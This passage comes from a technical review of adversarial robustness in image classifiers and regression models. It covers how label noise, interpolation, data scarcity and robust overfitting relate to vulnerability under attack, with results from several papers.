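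Several earlier papers had reported that Bayesian networks resist attack for this reason. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, found implementation errors in the published code, and the evidence of robustness disappeared once they corrected them. They then trained their own Bayesian networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. One of their methods was Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is slow but samples from the exact distribution if it runs for long enough. None of the networks withstood even fairly simple projected gradient attacks. Using disagreement to detect adversarial examples also failed, even when the attacker tried only to cause a wrong label and not to avoid detection.

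An attack on an ensemble should raise the loss of the averaged prediction. Some studies instead averaged the gradients of the separate networks, which raises the average of their losses. With the usual loss functions, an attacker can increase that average by making a few networks extremely wrong while the averaged prediction stays correct, so this weaker attack can make an ensemble look more robust than it is.

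Feng and colleagues accept one theoretical argument for Bayesian robustness, that the gradients an attacker relies on vanish on the data manifold as the amount of training data approaches infinity. Their experiments show that this gives no meaningful protection in practice. However, even exact Bayesian averaging is conditional on one training set. It covers many networks consistent with that set, so it is a stronger test than changing random seeds, but the definition of variance requires averaging over different training sets.

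### Measuring variance by splitting the data

Yu and colleagues came closer to the definition by training networks on separate parts of the data. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Split the training set at random into two halves and train a network on each.
2. At each test image, compute half the squared distance between the two networks' outputs. This estimates the variance.
3. Compute the average squared error of the two networks and subtract the variance. The remainder estimates the bias.
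4. Average over all test images, and over repeated splits if there are any.

Suppose the correct output is (1, 0), and the two networks give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5). Their outputs differ by (0.4, −0.4), which has a squared length of 0.32, and the estimated variance is half of that, 0.16. Their squared errors are 0.02 and 0.50, which average 0.26, and subtracting the variance leaves 0.10 for the bias. Halving the data probably makes both estimates higher than they would be with the full training set.

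They applied this to adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a ten-class part of ImageNet, and varied the training budget ε. On CIFAR-10, ε ranged from 0 to 20/255 per pixel value, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. Adversarial training could plausibly raise or lower variance on clean test images. It restricts what a network can learn, which should raise bias and lower variance, but it also forces the decision boundary to bend around every training image, which should raise variance.

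Bias rose steadily with the training budget and made up most of the error throughout, while variance rose and then fell. These results contradicted both guesses. Variance peaked near the smallest budget at which the network could no longer fit its attacked training images, which Yu and colleagues define as an attacked training error above 2%. The pattern held on all three datasets, with both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets, and with early stopping, which lowered variance but slightly increased bias.

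At moderate budgets, these networks overfit: they fit their attacked training images almost perfectly but still make many errors on clean test images. Most of this error was bias, meaning that networks trained on different images tended to be wrong in the same way, although textbooks usually associate a train-test gap with high variance. Adding unlabelled images to the training data reduced both bias and variance, and starting from a pre-trained network mainly reduced bias, so bias does not simply mean that the network is too small.

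Yu and colleagues used this pattern to test a popular picture of adversarial training, in which each training point sits in a small box and the network must draw a boundary that avoids all the boxes. They trained networks on 20 points in a two-dimensional version of this task. As the boxes grew, the boundary became more jagged and differed more from one sample of points to the next, so variance kept rising. In a 20-dimensional version, variance rose and then fell, as it had for photographs. The jagged-boundary picture is therefore misleading for images, which have thousands of dimensions.

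Even logistic regression, whose decision boundary is always flat, showed the peak in variance when trained adversarially on 100-dimensional data. In deep networks, noise produced the peak only if it was redrawn for each batch. Adding noise to the images once, before training, made both bias and variance rise steadily.

### Bias and variance on attacked inputs

All of these measurements use clean test images, so they concern the cost of adversarial training and not vulnerability itself. In an appendix, Yu and colleagues define the same quantities under attack. Let δ(T) be the worst change within the budget for the network trained on sample T. Then

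adversarial variance = average over T of ‖f(x + δ(T); T) − m‖²

adversarial bias = ‖y − m‖²

where m is the average over T of f(x + δ(T); T). The two add up to the expected squared error under attack. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial variance was small compared with the adversarial bias at all the attack budgets they tried. They discuss this as a result about adversarially trained networks. Their range of training budgets starts at zero, which is ordinary training, but they give no separate figures for ordinary networks under attack.

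A small adversarial variance does not prove that networks share their weaknesses, because its definition lets the attacker change the image differently for each network. Suppose two networks give the correct class a score of 1 on a clean image, and each has a weakness that the other lacks. A change that exploits one network's weakness lowers that network's score to 0 but has no effect on the other. Under separate attacks both scores are 0, so the adversarial variance is 0 and the adversarial bias is as large as it can be. If both networks receive the same altered image, one gives a score of 0 and the other gives 1, for an average of 0.5. Only tests that use the same altered input for every model, such as attacks on ensembles, can reveal whether the errors are shared.

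Aboutalebi, Shafiee and colleagues (2020), in *Vulnerability Under Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured ordinarily trained networks under attack, using four designs trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with five random seeds each. As the attack grew stronger, the variance of the loss increased in almost all cases, but the increase was small compared with the rise in bias. The variance of the accuracy first rose and then fell, because a strong enough attack brings every network's accuracy close to zero.

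These results are weaker evidence about variance than they seem, because the five networks of each design shared one training set and the variance is that of the overall accuracy or loss. Two networks can both be 90% accurate while making errors on entirely different images, in which case their accuracies have zero variance even though their predictions disagree on many images.

Aboutalebi and colleagues also derive a formula for squared loss, which treats the networks as linear over the short distance of the attack. The attack changes the average network's output by c, the product of that network's gradient and the change to the input. The bias becomes the square of the difference between the original error and c. They add to the variance only a term proportional to the networks' existing disagreement on the clean input, and omit the square of the disagreement that the attack creates. If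 all the networks agree on the clean input, but the attack raises the output of half of them by 0.3 and lowers the rest by 0.3, the true variance is 0.09 and the formula gives zero. The formula therefore can't be used to argue that attacks mostly affect bias, though their measurements don't depend on it.

### Whether high bias causes vulnerability

Both decompositions attribute most of the attacked loss to bias, but this does not show that models are vulnerable because of high bias (underfitting) rather than high variance. A large bias at attacked inputs only means that the models are reliably wrong there, and does not explain why. An explanation based on bias would have to refer to something measured without the attack, such as bias on clean inputs.

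High clean bias is neither necessary nor sufficient for vulnerability. In an artificial task from Tsipras and colleagues, the rule that does best on clean inputs is wrong on only 0.05% of them, but on more than 99% of attacked inputs. A predictor that always gives the same answer has a large clean bias, but no attacker can change its output.

Adversarial training also moves clean bias and vulnerability in opposite directions. As Yu and colleagues increased the training budget, clean bias rose, while bias under a strong attack fell. If clean bias caused vulnerability, the networks with the most clean bias should have been the easiest to fool, but they were not.

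The claim is more plausible for linear classifiers, which can be vulnerable because they lack flexibility. A deep network with enough units can represent a robust classifier, but as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, training won't necessarily find one, and ordinary training doesn't optimize for robustness.

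## How fitting noisy labels makes a model vulnerable

Overfitting to noisy labels can make a model vulnerable even when its clean test error stays low. Most large training sets contain some wrong labels, and a big enough network will fit them along with the right ones. When the overfitting is benign, it adds almost no error on ordinary test inputs, but an attacker can still find inputs the model gets wrong.

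### Rare errors within easy reach

Benign overfitting is possible because a model can confine its errors to tiny regions. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label is always "positive". In a training set of 10,000 inputs, 100 (1%) are mislabelled "negative". A classifier can fit every label by predicting "negative" on an interval of width 0.000001 around each mislabelled point and "positive" everywhere else. These intervals cover 0.01% of the range, so the clean test error is 0.01%.

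An attacker who can move an input by 0.005 in either direction has about 100 training points within reach, and needs only one of them to be mislabelled. For m training points within reach,

probability that at least one is mislabelled = 1 − 0.99^m

This is 63% for m = 100. A budget of 0.025 puts about 500 points within reach and raises the probability to over 99%.

The calculation assumes that the model fits every training label, that labelling mistakes are independent and equally likely everywhere, and that the attacker can reach m training points without changing the correct answer. The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy. On the 500-dimensional sphere that Gilmer and colleagues studied, the attack moved inputs by much less than the distance between even the closest of 10,000 random points. An attacker limited to moves that small would typically reach none of those points, so m would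 be 0.

### Experiments with added label noise

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, turned this argument into a theorem. Suppose that k balls of radius ρ together contain a share c₁ of the data, that each ball contains at least a share c₂/k, and that the correct label is the same throughout each ball. Each training label is wrong with probability η. If the number of training examples n satisfies

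n ≥ (k / (η·c₂)) · ln(k/p)

then, with probability at least 1 − p, every classifier that fits all n labels has an attacked error of at least c₁ for a budget of 2ρ.

The proof works like the example above. Each training example has a probability of at least ηc₂/k of landing in a given ball with a wrong label, so with enough examples every ball almost certainly contains a mislabelled one. Any two points in a ball are at most 2ρ apart, so an attacker can move any input in the ball to the mislabelled point. If 100 separate balls each hold 1% of the data, 1% of labels are wrong and p = 5%, about 76,000 training examples are enough to guarantee an attacked error of 100%.

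To test the idea, Sanyal and colleagues made 4,000 training images by adding random pixel noise to one MNIST image of a 0 and one of a 1. They flipped some of the labels, trained a small network, and attacked it with projected gradient descent. When the pixel noise was strong, the network could fit the wrong labels. Over a range of label noise rates, its clean test error stayed close to zero while its error under attack jumped.

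When the pixel noise was weak, the images in each class were nearly identical. The network could not distinguish the mislabelled images from the rest, so it could not fit their labels, and both its clean test error and its error under attack stayed low. In this experiment, wrong labels in the training set caused harm only when the network fit them.

The order of events during training also supports this explanation. After 20 iterations, the network had fitted the correctly labelled images but not the mislabelled ones, and there were few adversarial examples. By iteration 160, it had fitted the wrong labels too, and there were many more adversarial examples. Most of them lay close to mislabelled training images in the network's internal representation. Stopping training early would have prevented much of this vulnerability.

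Sanyal and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave random labels to part of the full MNIST training set. As the noise increased, error under attack rose sharply, while clean test error rose much more slowly. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) reproduces later results that extend this to CIFAR-10. By Paleka and Sanyal's rough reading, a network trained with 70% label noise reached 80% error under attack at a budget of 0.001, while one trained with 10% noise reached that error at a budget of 0.004.

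### Which examples robust training leaves unfitted

If fitting wrong labels makes a network vulnerable, we would expect networks trained to resist attack not to fit them. Sanyal and colleagues inspected every training image that such networks misclassified and found that some labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 are wrong. Ordinary networks had fitted these labels, but networks produced by adversarial training or by TRADES, a related method from Zhang and colleagues, had not.

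They then gave random labels to 15% of the MNIST training images. An ordinary network fitted the whole training set, while an adversarially trained one misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. But the adversarially trained network must still have fitted most of the wrong labels. Of the 60,000 training images, 9,000 received random labels, and about 8,100 of those labels would have been wrong, since a random label is right a tenth of the time.

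Robust training also fails to fit some correctly labelled images. Sanyal and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks with different ℓ2 budgets, and clean training accuracy fell from 99.98% with ordinary training to 86.03% with a budget of 1.0. Labelling mistakes alone are unlikely to explain a 14-point drop. On CIFAR-10, the images that adversarially trained networks misclassified tended to be unusual for their class. Sanyal and colleagues measured how unusual an image was by how much less likely a network was to classify it correctly when it was left out of the training set. Training has little basis for distinguishing an unusual dog from a cat labelled "dog", because few other training images support either label.

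### The curse of sample size

The same problem arises in regression, where a model predicts a number and the noise is measurement error. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, asked how well any method that fits its training data exactly can perform under attack. In their setting, each observed value is

yᵢ = f*(xᵢ) + ξᵢ

where f* is the true function and ξᵢ is random noise. They measure risk as the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the true value, and consider the worst case over all functions of a given smoothness β.

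Without an attack, the lowest achievable worst-case risk shrinks in proportion to n^(−2β/(2β+d)), where n is the number of training points and d is the number of input dimensions, whether or not the method must reproduce every noisy value. This is plausible because one can take the best ordinary estimate and change it only at the n training points, so that it passes through the observed values. A new input almost never lands exactly on one of those points, so the clean risk stays the same.

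An attacker can move the input onto them. For exact fitting with an attack budget of ε, Peng and Yang show that the best achievable risk is, up to constant factors,

ε^(2·min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β+d)) + average over x of E[ max ξᵢ² over training points within ε of x ]

The first term measures how much the true function can change within the budget, and the second is the ordinary estimation error. Both apply to any method. Exact fitting adds the third term, the expected square of the largest noise value within the attacker's reach.

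More data normally improves an estimate, but it also gives an attacker more noise values to choose from. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the largest of 100 values is typically about 2.7 in size, and the largest of 10,000 is about 4.0, so the squared error from the noise rises from about 7 to about 16. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size. In the earlier classification example, doubling the training set to 20,000 points similarly puts 200 of them within reach of an attacker with the smaller budget, and the error under attack rises from 63% to 87%.

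Peng and Yang checked this in simulations with one input variable between −2 and 2. The table gives median risks for one true function, x³ − x, with 80 training points and noise with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The second and third methods take the local polynomial estimate and change it only at the training points. The last method uses weights that become infinite at each training point, which forces an exact fit.

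| Method | Distance from training values | Clean risk | Attacked risk, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial | No limit | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Local polynomial, changed at training points | At most 0.91 | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| Local polynomial, changed at training points | At most 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial, infinite weights | 0 | 0.093 | 0.827 |

The attacked risk rises as the model fits the training data more closely, although the clean risk hardly changes. For another function, with ε = 0.1, Peng and Yang increased the training set from 80 to 300 points. The ordinary local polynomial's attacked risk fell from 0.191 to 0.121, while the exact fit's rose from 1.233 to 2.246.

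They also trained a neural network to predict the fuel economy of cars from weight and horsepower. Between epochs 30 and 1,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the clean test error rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681, while the test error under attack more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042. The error under attack was lowest at epoch 20 and the clean error at epoch 30, so stopping when the clean error was lowest would have been slightly too late for robustness. This is also overfitting, in the sense that test error rose with further training, and the attack made it much easier to see.

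Peng and Yang's conclusion that networks which interpolate their training data are "fundamentally incapable" of achieving robustness is too strong for image classifiers. Their theory assumes that the data is spread over the whole input cube, and the extra risk depends on nε^d, roughly the number of training points within an attacker's reach. If 50,000 points were spread evenly over a 3,072-dimensional cube, the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image, an attacker at the centre would need an ℓ∞ budget of about 0.498 to have one point within reach on average. That budget is enough to turn almost any image grey. Peng and Yang acknowledge that more dimensions can protect an interpolating model, and error under attack rose less when they gave the fuel economy network all seven predictors.

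### Why networks are vulnerable with so little data

Paleka and Sanyal faced the same difficulty in classification. They proved a version of the earlier theorem that drops the assumptions about balls and holds for any bounded data distribution. Let N be the number of balls of radius ε/2 needed to cover all possible inputs. Once the number of training examples exceeds about N/η, up to a logarithmic factor, every classifier that fits all the labels has an error of at least 25% under attack. By their rough estimate, the theorem would require about 10^784 training images for MNIST at ε = 0.2. The real training set has 60,000 images, yet experiments on it show a strong effect.

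Closing this gap would require further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal consider points spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, with any rate of label noise below 100% and an ℓ2 budget below a quarter of the radius. Even with 1.01^d training points (about 19 trillion for d = 3,072), some classifier fits every label and has an attacked error close to zero when d is large. The training points are so far apart that the classifier can put a tiny region around each mislabelled one, and few inputs are close enough for an attacker to move them into these regions.

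The theorem also doesn't seem to explain the CIFAR-10 results even when we account for real images varying in fewer directions than they have pixels. For it to explain why a budget four times as large has the same effect as seven times as much label noise, the data would need to have about 1.4 dimensions, since 4^1.4 ≈ 7. Paleka and Sanyal consider fewer than two dimensions unrealistic for CIFAR-10.

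They suggest that networks do not confine wrong answers to tiny regions. In their example, all the data lie on a horizontal line in a plane. One classifier gives the wrong answer only on a tiny interval around each mislabelled point. Another gives it on a T-shaped region that is equally narrow on the line but wide just above it. Both make almost no errors on clean inputs, because these all lie on the line. With the second classifier, an attacker can cause an error by moving an input slightly upwards, without moving it along the line to a mislabelled point. About 1/η training points are then enough to make a substantial share of inputs vulnerable.

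This illustration does not show that networks behave this way. Paleka and Sanyal conjecture, but do not prove, that the number of training examples needed to make a network with one hidden layer vulnerable grows only polynomially with the number of dimensions.

Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, prove something similar for linear regression with more features than training examples. Many sets of weights then fit the data exactly, and they study the one with the smallest ℓ2 norm. If w is the list of weights, they show that

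ε²‖w‖₂² + clean risk ≤ attacked risk ≤ 2(ε²‖w‖₂² + clean risk)

where both sides are averaged over the training labels. Large weights therefore mean high attacked risk, even when clean risk is low.

A simplified case shows how noise produces large weights. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples with a million independent features each, and every input has a length of about 1. The true value is always 0, so the observed values are pure noise, with standard deviation 1. With so many features, the training inputs are almost perpendicular to one another, and the smallest weights that fit the data are close to

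w = ξ₁x₁ + ξ₂x₂ + … + ξ₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀

Because the inputs are nearly perpendicular, ‖w‖² is about ξ₁² + … + ξ₁₀₀₀², or about 1,000. A new random input is almost perpendicular to w, so the average squared error on clean inputs is 1,000/1,000,000 = 0.001. An attacker who moves the input by 0.1 in the direction of w changes the output by 0.1 × √1000 ≈ 3.2, which gives a squared error of about 10.

The attacker in this example never gets near a training point, since the nearest is about 1.4 away. A small step along w uses all 1,000 noise values at once. Fitted noise can therefore cause vulnerability even in spaces where training points are far apart, which the account based on tiny regions cannot explain. More data makes the problem worse here too, because each additional noisy example makes w longer.

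In the general version, Hao and Zhang prove that if the noise is not too small, clean risk approaches zero as the training set grows, while attacked risk grows without limit for any fixed budget. They prove a parallel result for very wide two-layer networks whose weights barely move during training. Ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, reduces attacked risk. But under further conditions, a penalty strong enough to keep attacked risk bounded makes clean risk shrink far more slowly. The conflict disappears if a few features carry nearly all the useful information, because a model can then use only those features.

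Fitting noisy labels does not always make a model vulnerable. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2021) proves that adversarially trained linear classifiers can fit noisy labels and still come close to the lowest possible adversarial risk under moderate perturbations.

### Random mistakes and human mistakes

Most of these results assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong. Paleka and Sanyal show that such uniform noise is nearly as harmful as a poisoner who chooses where to place the mislabelled examples. With twice the perturbation budget and a training set larger by a logarithmic factor, uniform noise causes at least half the attacked error that the poisoner can guarantee.

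Human labelling mistakes are not uniform, and people probably make more of them on unusual images. Paleka and Sanyal model this with data in which half the inputs belong to a few common types and half to many rare ones. A wrong label on a common type can make many similar inputs vulnerable to attack, while one on a rare type affects only that type. Most rare types do not appear in the training set at all, so if all the mistakes fall on rare types, a classifier can fit every label and still keep its error under attack low.

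Paleka and Sanyal trained ResNet34 networks on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that human annotators had relabelled, until the networks fitted the new labels. A majority vote of three people gave the wrong label to about 9% of the CIFAR-10 images and 40% of the CIFAR-100 images. The comparison networks were trained on the original labels or on labels with the same amount of uniform noise. On both datasets, uniform noise made networks more vulnerable than human mistakes did. On CIFAR-10, the network that had fitted the human mistakes was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels.

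The mislabelled CIFAR-10 images were also less typical of their classes than average, as the model with rare types predicts. So although experiments with random labels show that fitting noise can cause vulnerability, they probably overstate how much ordinary labelling mistakes contribute.

### Exact fitting without noise

According to Hao and Zhang, the linear model they study is robust if it fits noise-free data, because its weights are then no larger than the true ones. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, found that fitting such data exactly can still do some harm. The two results are compatible because Hao and Zhang ask whether risk under attack grows without limit, while Donhauser and colleagues ask whether a model that fits less closely would do better.

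Donhauser and colleagues also study linear regression with more dimensions than training examples, but allow the attacker to move inputs only in directions that do not affect the true answer. With too few examples, the weights that fit the data exactly are too small in the direction that matters and nonzero in directions that don't. An attacker can exploit only the second error. A ridge penalty increases the first error but reduces the second faster, so some penalty lowers the expected prediction error under attack.

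Their formula gives the size of the effect. With twice as many dimensions as examples, no noise and an ℓ2 budget of 0.4, exact fitting gives a clean risk of 0.500 and an attacked risk of 0.766. A ridge penalty of 0.2 raises the clean risk to 0.517 and lowers the attacked risk to 0.746. The drop in attacked risk is small compared with the unlimited growth that fitted noise can cause.

They saw the same pattern in neural networks trained to tell 1s from 3s in MNIST, after removing images that might introduce noise. Networks stopped early had better robust accuracy than networks trained to convergence. In adversarially trained linear classifiers, they found that adding a moderate number of wrong labels reduced error under attack, because the classifier could no longer fit all its training data. A well-chosen ridge penalty still worked better.

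### Whether clean labels are enough

The experiment with human labels suggests that fitting noise is not the main cause of adversarial vulnerability on CIFAR-10. If it were, correcting the labels should make a network much harder to attack. But replacing labels that had a 9% error rate with the original ones made almost no difference to robustness, and ordinary networks trained on the original labels are still easy to fool. The original labels contain a few mistakes too, so the test is imperfect, but those few are unlikely to matter so much more than the 9%.

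Avoiding interpolation does not guarantee robustness either. Szegedy and colleagues trained a linear classifier with extreme weight decay that was far from fitting every training label, and they could still fool it on every image.

Sanyal and colleagues themselves say that removing noisy labels does not make networks robust. They argue that ordinary training also favours decision boundaries that are too simple. In one of their examples, all labels are correct and a straight line separates the two classes perfectly, but the line has to pass close to some of the data. A staircase-shaped boundary leaves more room on both sides. The guaranteed harm is tiny, though, because the theorem shows only that the straight line's error under attack is at least 0.05%.

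Sanyal and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-100 provides better evidence. Each image has a fine label, such as a particular kind of animal, and a broad label that covers several fine ones. They trained one network on the broad labels and another on the fine labels, then added up the second network's outputs within each broad class to predict the broad label. The second network had a lower error under attack at every attack budget they tested. Cleaner labels cannot explain this, because the fine label determines the broad one, so the fine labels contain at least as many mistakes.

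## Overfitting in adversarial training

An ordinary network usually fails under attack on both training and test images. Adversarial training can make a network resist attacks on its training images, but this resistance may not carry over to new images. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, adversarially trained a large network on CIFAR-10 until it correctly classified almost all of its attacked training images. The network then classified about 87% of clean test images correctly but only 47% of attacked ones, roughly 50 percentage points below its accuracy on attacked training images. It had overfitted in the sense that its test accuracy was lower than its training accuracy, mostly under attack. On MNIST, the same method gave about 90% accuracy on attacked test images, with a small gap between training and test accuracy.

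### Robust accuracy can need more data

To find out whether the cause was a shortage of data, Schmidt and colleagues studied an artificial task. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input is

x = y·θ + σ·(independent normal noise in each coordinate)

where θ is a fixed list of d numbers with length √d, which the learner doesn't know. The noise level σ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4). Schmidt and colleagues prove that one training example is then enough for a clean error of at most 1%, with high probability. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier.

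Suppose d = 10,000, every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1, and σ = 5. After one example, each weight is the correct value of ±1 plus noise five times as large. On a clean input, the noise in the 10,000 weights mostly cancels. The score for the correct class averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so about one input in 20,000 is misclassified. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε lowers that score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the noise doesn't cancel in that sum. Averaging n examples divides the noise by √n.

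| Training examples | Average size of a weight | Drop in score at ε = 0.4 | Attacked error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.07 | 16,300 | 99% |
| 2 | 2.93 | 11,700 | 83% |
| 5 | 1.96 | 7,800 | 4% |
| 10 | 1.51 | 6,000 | under 0.01% |

Schmidt and colleagues prove that, in a Gaussian data model with d input dimensions and noise σ of order d^(1/4), every learning method needs at least a constant times ε²√d / log d examples for good accuracy against perturbations of size ε. Simple averaging succeeds with a constant times ε²√d. For a fixed ε, robust accuracy therefore takes on the order of √d examples, up to a log factor, while one example is enough for clean accuracy. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55, but the theorem doesn't specify the constants.

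The proof of the lower limit treats θ as random, with each coordinate drawn from a normal distribution. After n examples, the learner has an estimate of θ whose coordinates typically have size √(n/(σ² + n)). Given what the learner knows, new positive inputs form a cloud centred on this estimate, and new negative inputs form an identical cloud centred on its negative. If no coordinate of the estimate is larger than ε in magnitude, the attacker can subtract the estimate from every positive input and add it to every negative one. Both clouds then have the same centre, and any classifier gets half the inputs wrong on average. The largest of d coordinates is about √(2 ln d) times the typical size, so the attack works when n is below roughly ε²σ²/(2 ln d).

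This attacker needs to know the training data but not the classifier, and the same change fools every model trained on that data. Adversarial examples could therefore transfer between models simply because the models share a training sample that is too small.

The amount of extra data needed for robustness depends on the task. In a second model, every coordinate of the input is +1 or −1 and agrees with the class pattern slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust than to be accurate. But a classifier that first replaces each number with its sign undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is enough for both accuracy and robustness. On MNIST, where images are nearly black and white, adding a similar thresholding layer sharply reduced the number of images that networks needed for robust accuracy. The layer made no significant difference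 on CIFAR-10.

Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of real data. On SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, accuracy on clean images levelled off at a much smaller training set size than accuracy on attacked images. They conjecture that current models are vulnerable because they fail to generalise. This explanation fits adversarially trained networks but not ordinary ones, which fail even on attacked versions of their training images.

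### Attacked test error that rises during training

Tracking test error under attack throughout training shows whether the later epochs helped or hurt, which the gap between training and test error at the end cannot show. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) did this in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeating the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, after 100 and 150 epochs. Test error under attack fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of the run, while training loss under attack kept falling. This rise in test error under attack with further training is called robust overfitting.

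The same pattern appeared on four datasets and with both common norms. For each run, the table shows the lowest test error under attack and the average over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | ℓ∞, lowest | ℓ∞, final | ℓ2, lowest | ℓ2, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0% | 45.6% | 25.2% | 26.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 56.8% | 62.5% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% | 63.0% | 94.8% |

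For ImageNet, Rice and colleagues continued training publicly released models, which had performed better when their developers stopped training them. The final ℓ∞ figure has a spread of almost 9 points over the last epochs, but the deterioration is far larger.

Overfitting begins just after the learning rate drops, but the suddenness of the drop does not seem to be the cause. When Rice and colleagues tried several smoother schedules, the error curves became smoother, but the networks still overfitted, and none reached as low an error as with the abrupt schedule.

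Robust overfitting had distorted comparisons between training methods, and much of the apparent progress since plain adversarial training had come from stopping at the right time. Zhang, Xing and colleagues' method, TRADES, had a reported error under attack of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which researchers considered a substantial improvement over plain adversarial training. That figure came from a network saved partway through the run. When Rice and colleagues let TRADES run to the end, its error rose from 44.1% to 50.6%. When they stopped plain adversarial training at its best point, with the same network design and the same attack, its error was 42.3%.

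Using test error to choose when to stop training leaks information from the test set. In a further experiment with a smaller network, Rice and colleagues instead chose the stopping point using 1,000 images held out from the training data. The test error under attack was 46.9%, almost the same as the lowest in the run, 46.7%.

### Why clean accuracy survives

Networks that overfit in adversarial training still classify clean images well. In *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Li and Li (2025) point out that on CIFAR-10, accuracy stays above 80% on clean test images but ends near 50% on attacked ones. They explain this combination with a simple construction, which starts from an ordinary classifier that is accurate but vulnerable. Each training image is surrounded by a ball with a radius equal to the attack budget. Inside each ball, the new classifier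 always gives the label of that training image. Everywhere else, it gives the same answers as the ordinary classifier.

A classifier that is accurate on clean images but easy to fool can be modified to give each training image's label to every point in a ball around it, with the attack budget as the radius. No attack on a training image can then succeed, because the altered image stays inside the ball. New images almost never fall inside one of these balls, so clean test error stays low and test images remain as easy to attack as before. The construction works if the two classes lie more than twice the budget apart, so that balls with different labels don't overlap. It also shows why attacking the images afresh at every training step doesn't prevent memorisation. The network never trains on exactly the same altered image twice, but all altered versions of an image lie in the same ball and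 have the same label.

Li and Li prove that a network can approximate this classifier with roughly N × D extra parameters, for N training images of D dimensions. For CIFAR-10 that is about 154 million, before constants and logarithmic factors. In the worst case, the number of parameters a truly robust classifier needs grows exponentially with D. Memorising may therefore reduce error on attacked training images with fewer parameters, though this alone doesn't prove that training finds such a solution.

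In one simplified setting, adversarial training provably produces a network that classifies new clean inputs correctly but fails when they are attacked. Each input consists of several patches, one of which carries a signal for the class while the others contain noise. During training, the attacker can weaken the signal but can't change the noise. The network first learns the signal, which is enough to classify clean inputs. Learning more of it then hardly reduces the loss on attacked inputs, because the attack removes almost all of the signal. The network instead reduces the loss by memorising the noise in each training input. It can still classify a new clean input, which has its full signal, but it fails on a new attacked input because the signal is weak and the noise is unfamiliar.

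In a simulation with 20 training inputs, the network reached 100% accuracy on attacked training inputs, 98.5% on clean test inputs and 17.5% on attacked test inputs. The last figure is less informative than it looks because the attack budget equalled the length of the signal, so an attacker could erase the signal completely and no classifier could have exceeded 50%. The proof uses a slightly smaller budget. A more serious limitation is that the proof's training attack does not change the noise. Real adversarial training changes every pixel, which should make relying on noise less effective.

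### Training images that a network can't learn robustly

Networks may not memorise all training images to the same extent. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) looked for images that robust training consistently fails to learn. For each of several network designs, they trained 60 models on CIFAR-10, using six training methods with ten random seeds each, and examined every model at its peak robust accuracy. With ResNet-18, a fairly small design, all 60 models failed to learn 5,217 of the 50,000 training images, compared with only 1,559 for a large Wide ResNet.

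Wrong labels can't account for most of the 5,217 images, because a larger network can learn many of them. Sanyal and colleagues had found that adversarially trained networks tend not to fit unusual images. Further training may force the network to fit them by memorising details that don't carry over to other images.

Lee and Chung prove that this can happen in a model similar to Li and Li's, with a second kind of signal that the network cannot represent. If every training input carries the learnable signal, the network's test error under attack approaches zero. But if a small share carry the second signal instead, the network memorises their noise, and an attacker can use the memorised patterns against new inputs that the network would otherwise have classified robustly. Test error under attack on those inputs is then at least about 50%. The training attack in this proof also does not change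 the noise, so the proof has the same limitation.

Their experiments on real images provide more direct evidence. They built CIFAR-10 training sets by replacing between 0% and 20% of the easy images with hard ones, then adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on each set. As the share of hard images increased, the gap between training and test accuracy under attack widened, and test accuracy under attack fell.

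Other explanations focus on the attack or the shape of the loss. The attack adapts to the network, so the altered training images late in a run differ from the earlier ones. In earlier work on student networks that learn from a robust teacher network, Lee and Chung linked overfitting to a shortage of altered images that transfer between teacher and student. They now regard that shortage as a symptom and the hard images as the cause.

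One explanation for this overfitting is that training reaches a sharp minimum, where a small change to the weights greatly increases the loss. Such a solution may fit the training images but not slightly different data. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) mentions a method called SAFER, which fine-tunes selected layers towards flatter minima to limit overfitting. Averaging the weights from many training steps has a similar aim. This explanation is compatible with the one based on memorisation, since memorising the noise in hard images could itself lead a network to a sharp minimum.

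### What reduces robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues compared early stopping with other standard remedies for overfitting, choosing the best setting of each. The other remedies included ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties, which discourage large weights; cutout, which hides part of each training image; and mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. All the networks had the same small architecture and were trained on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

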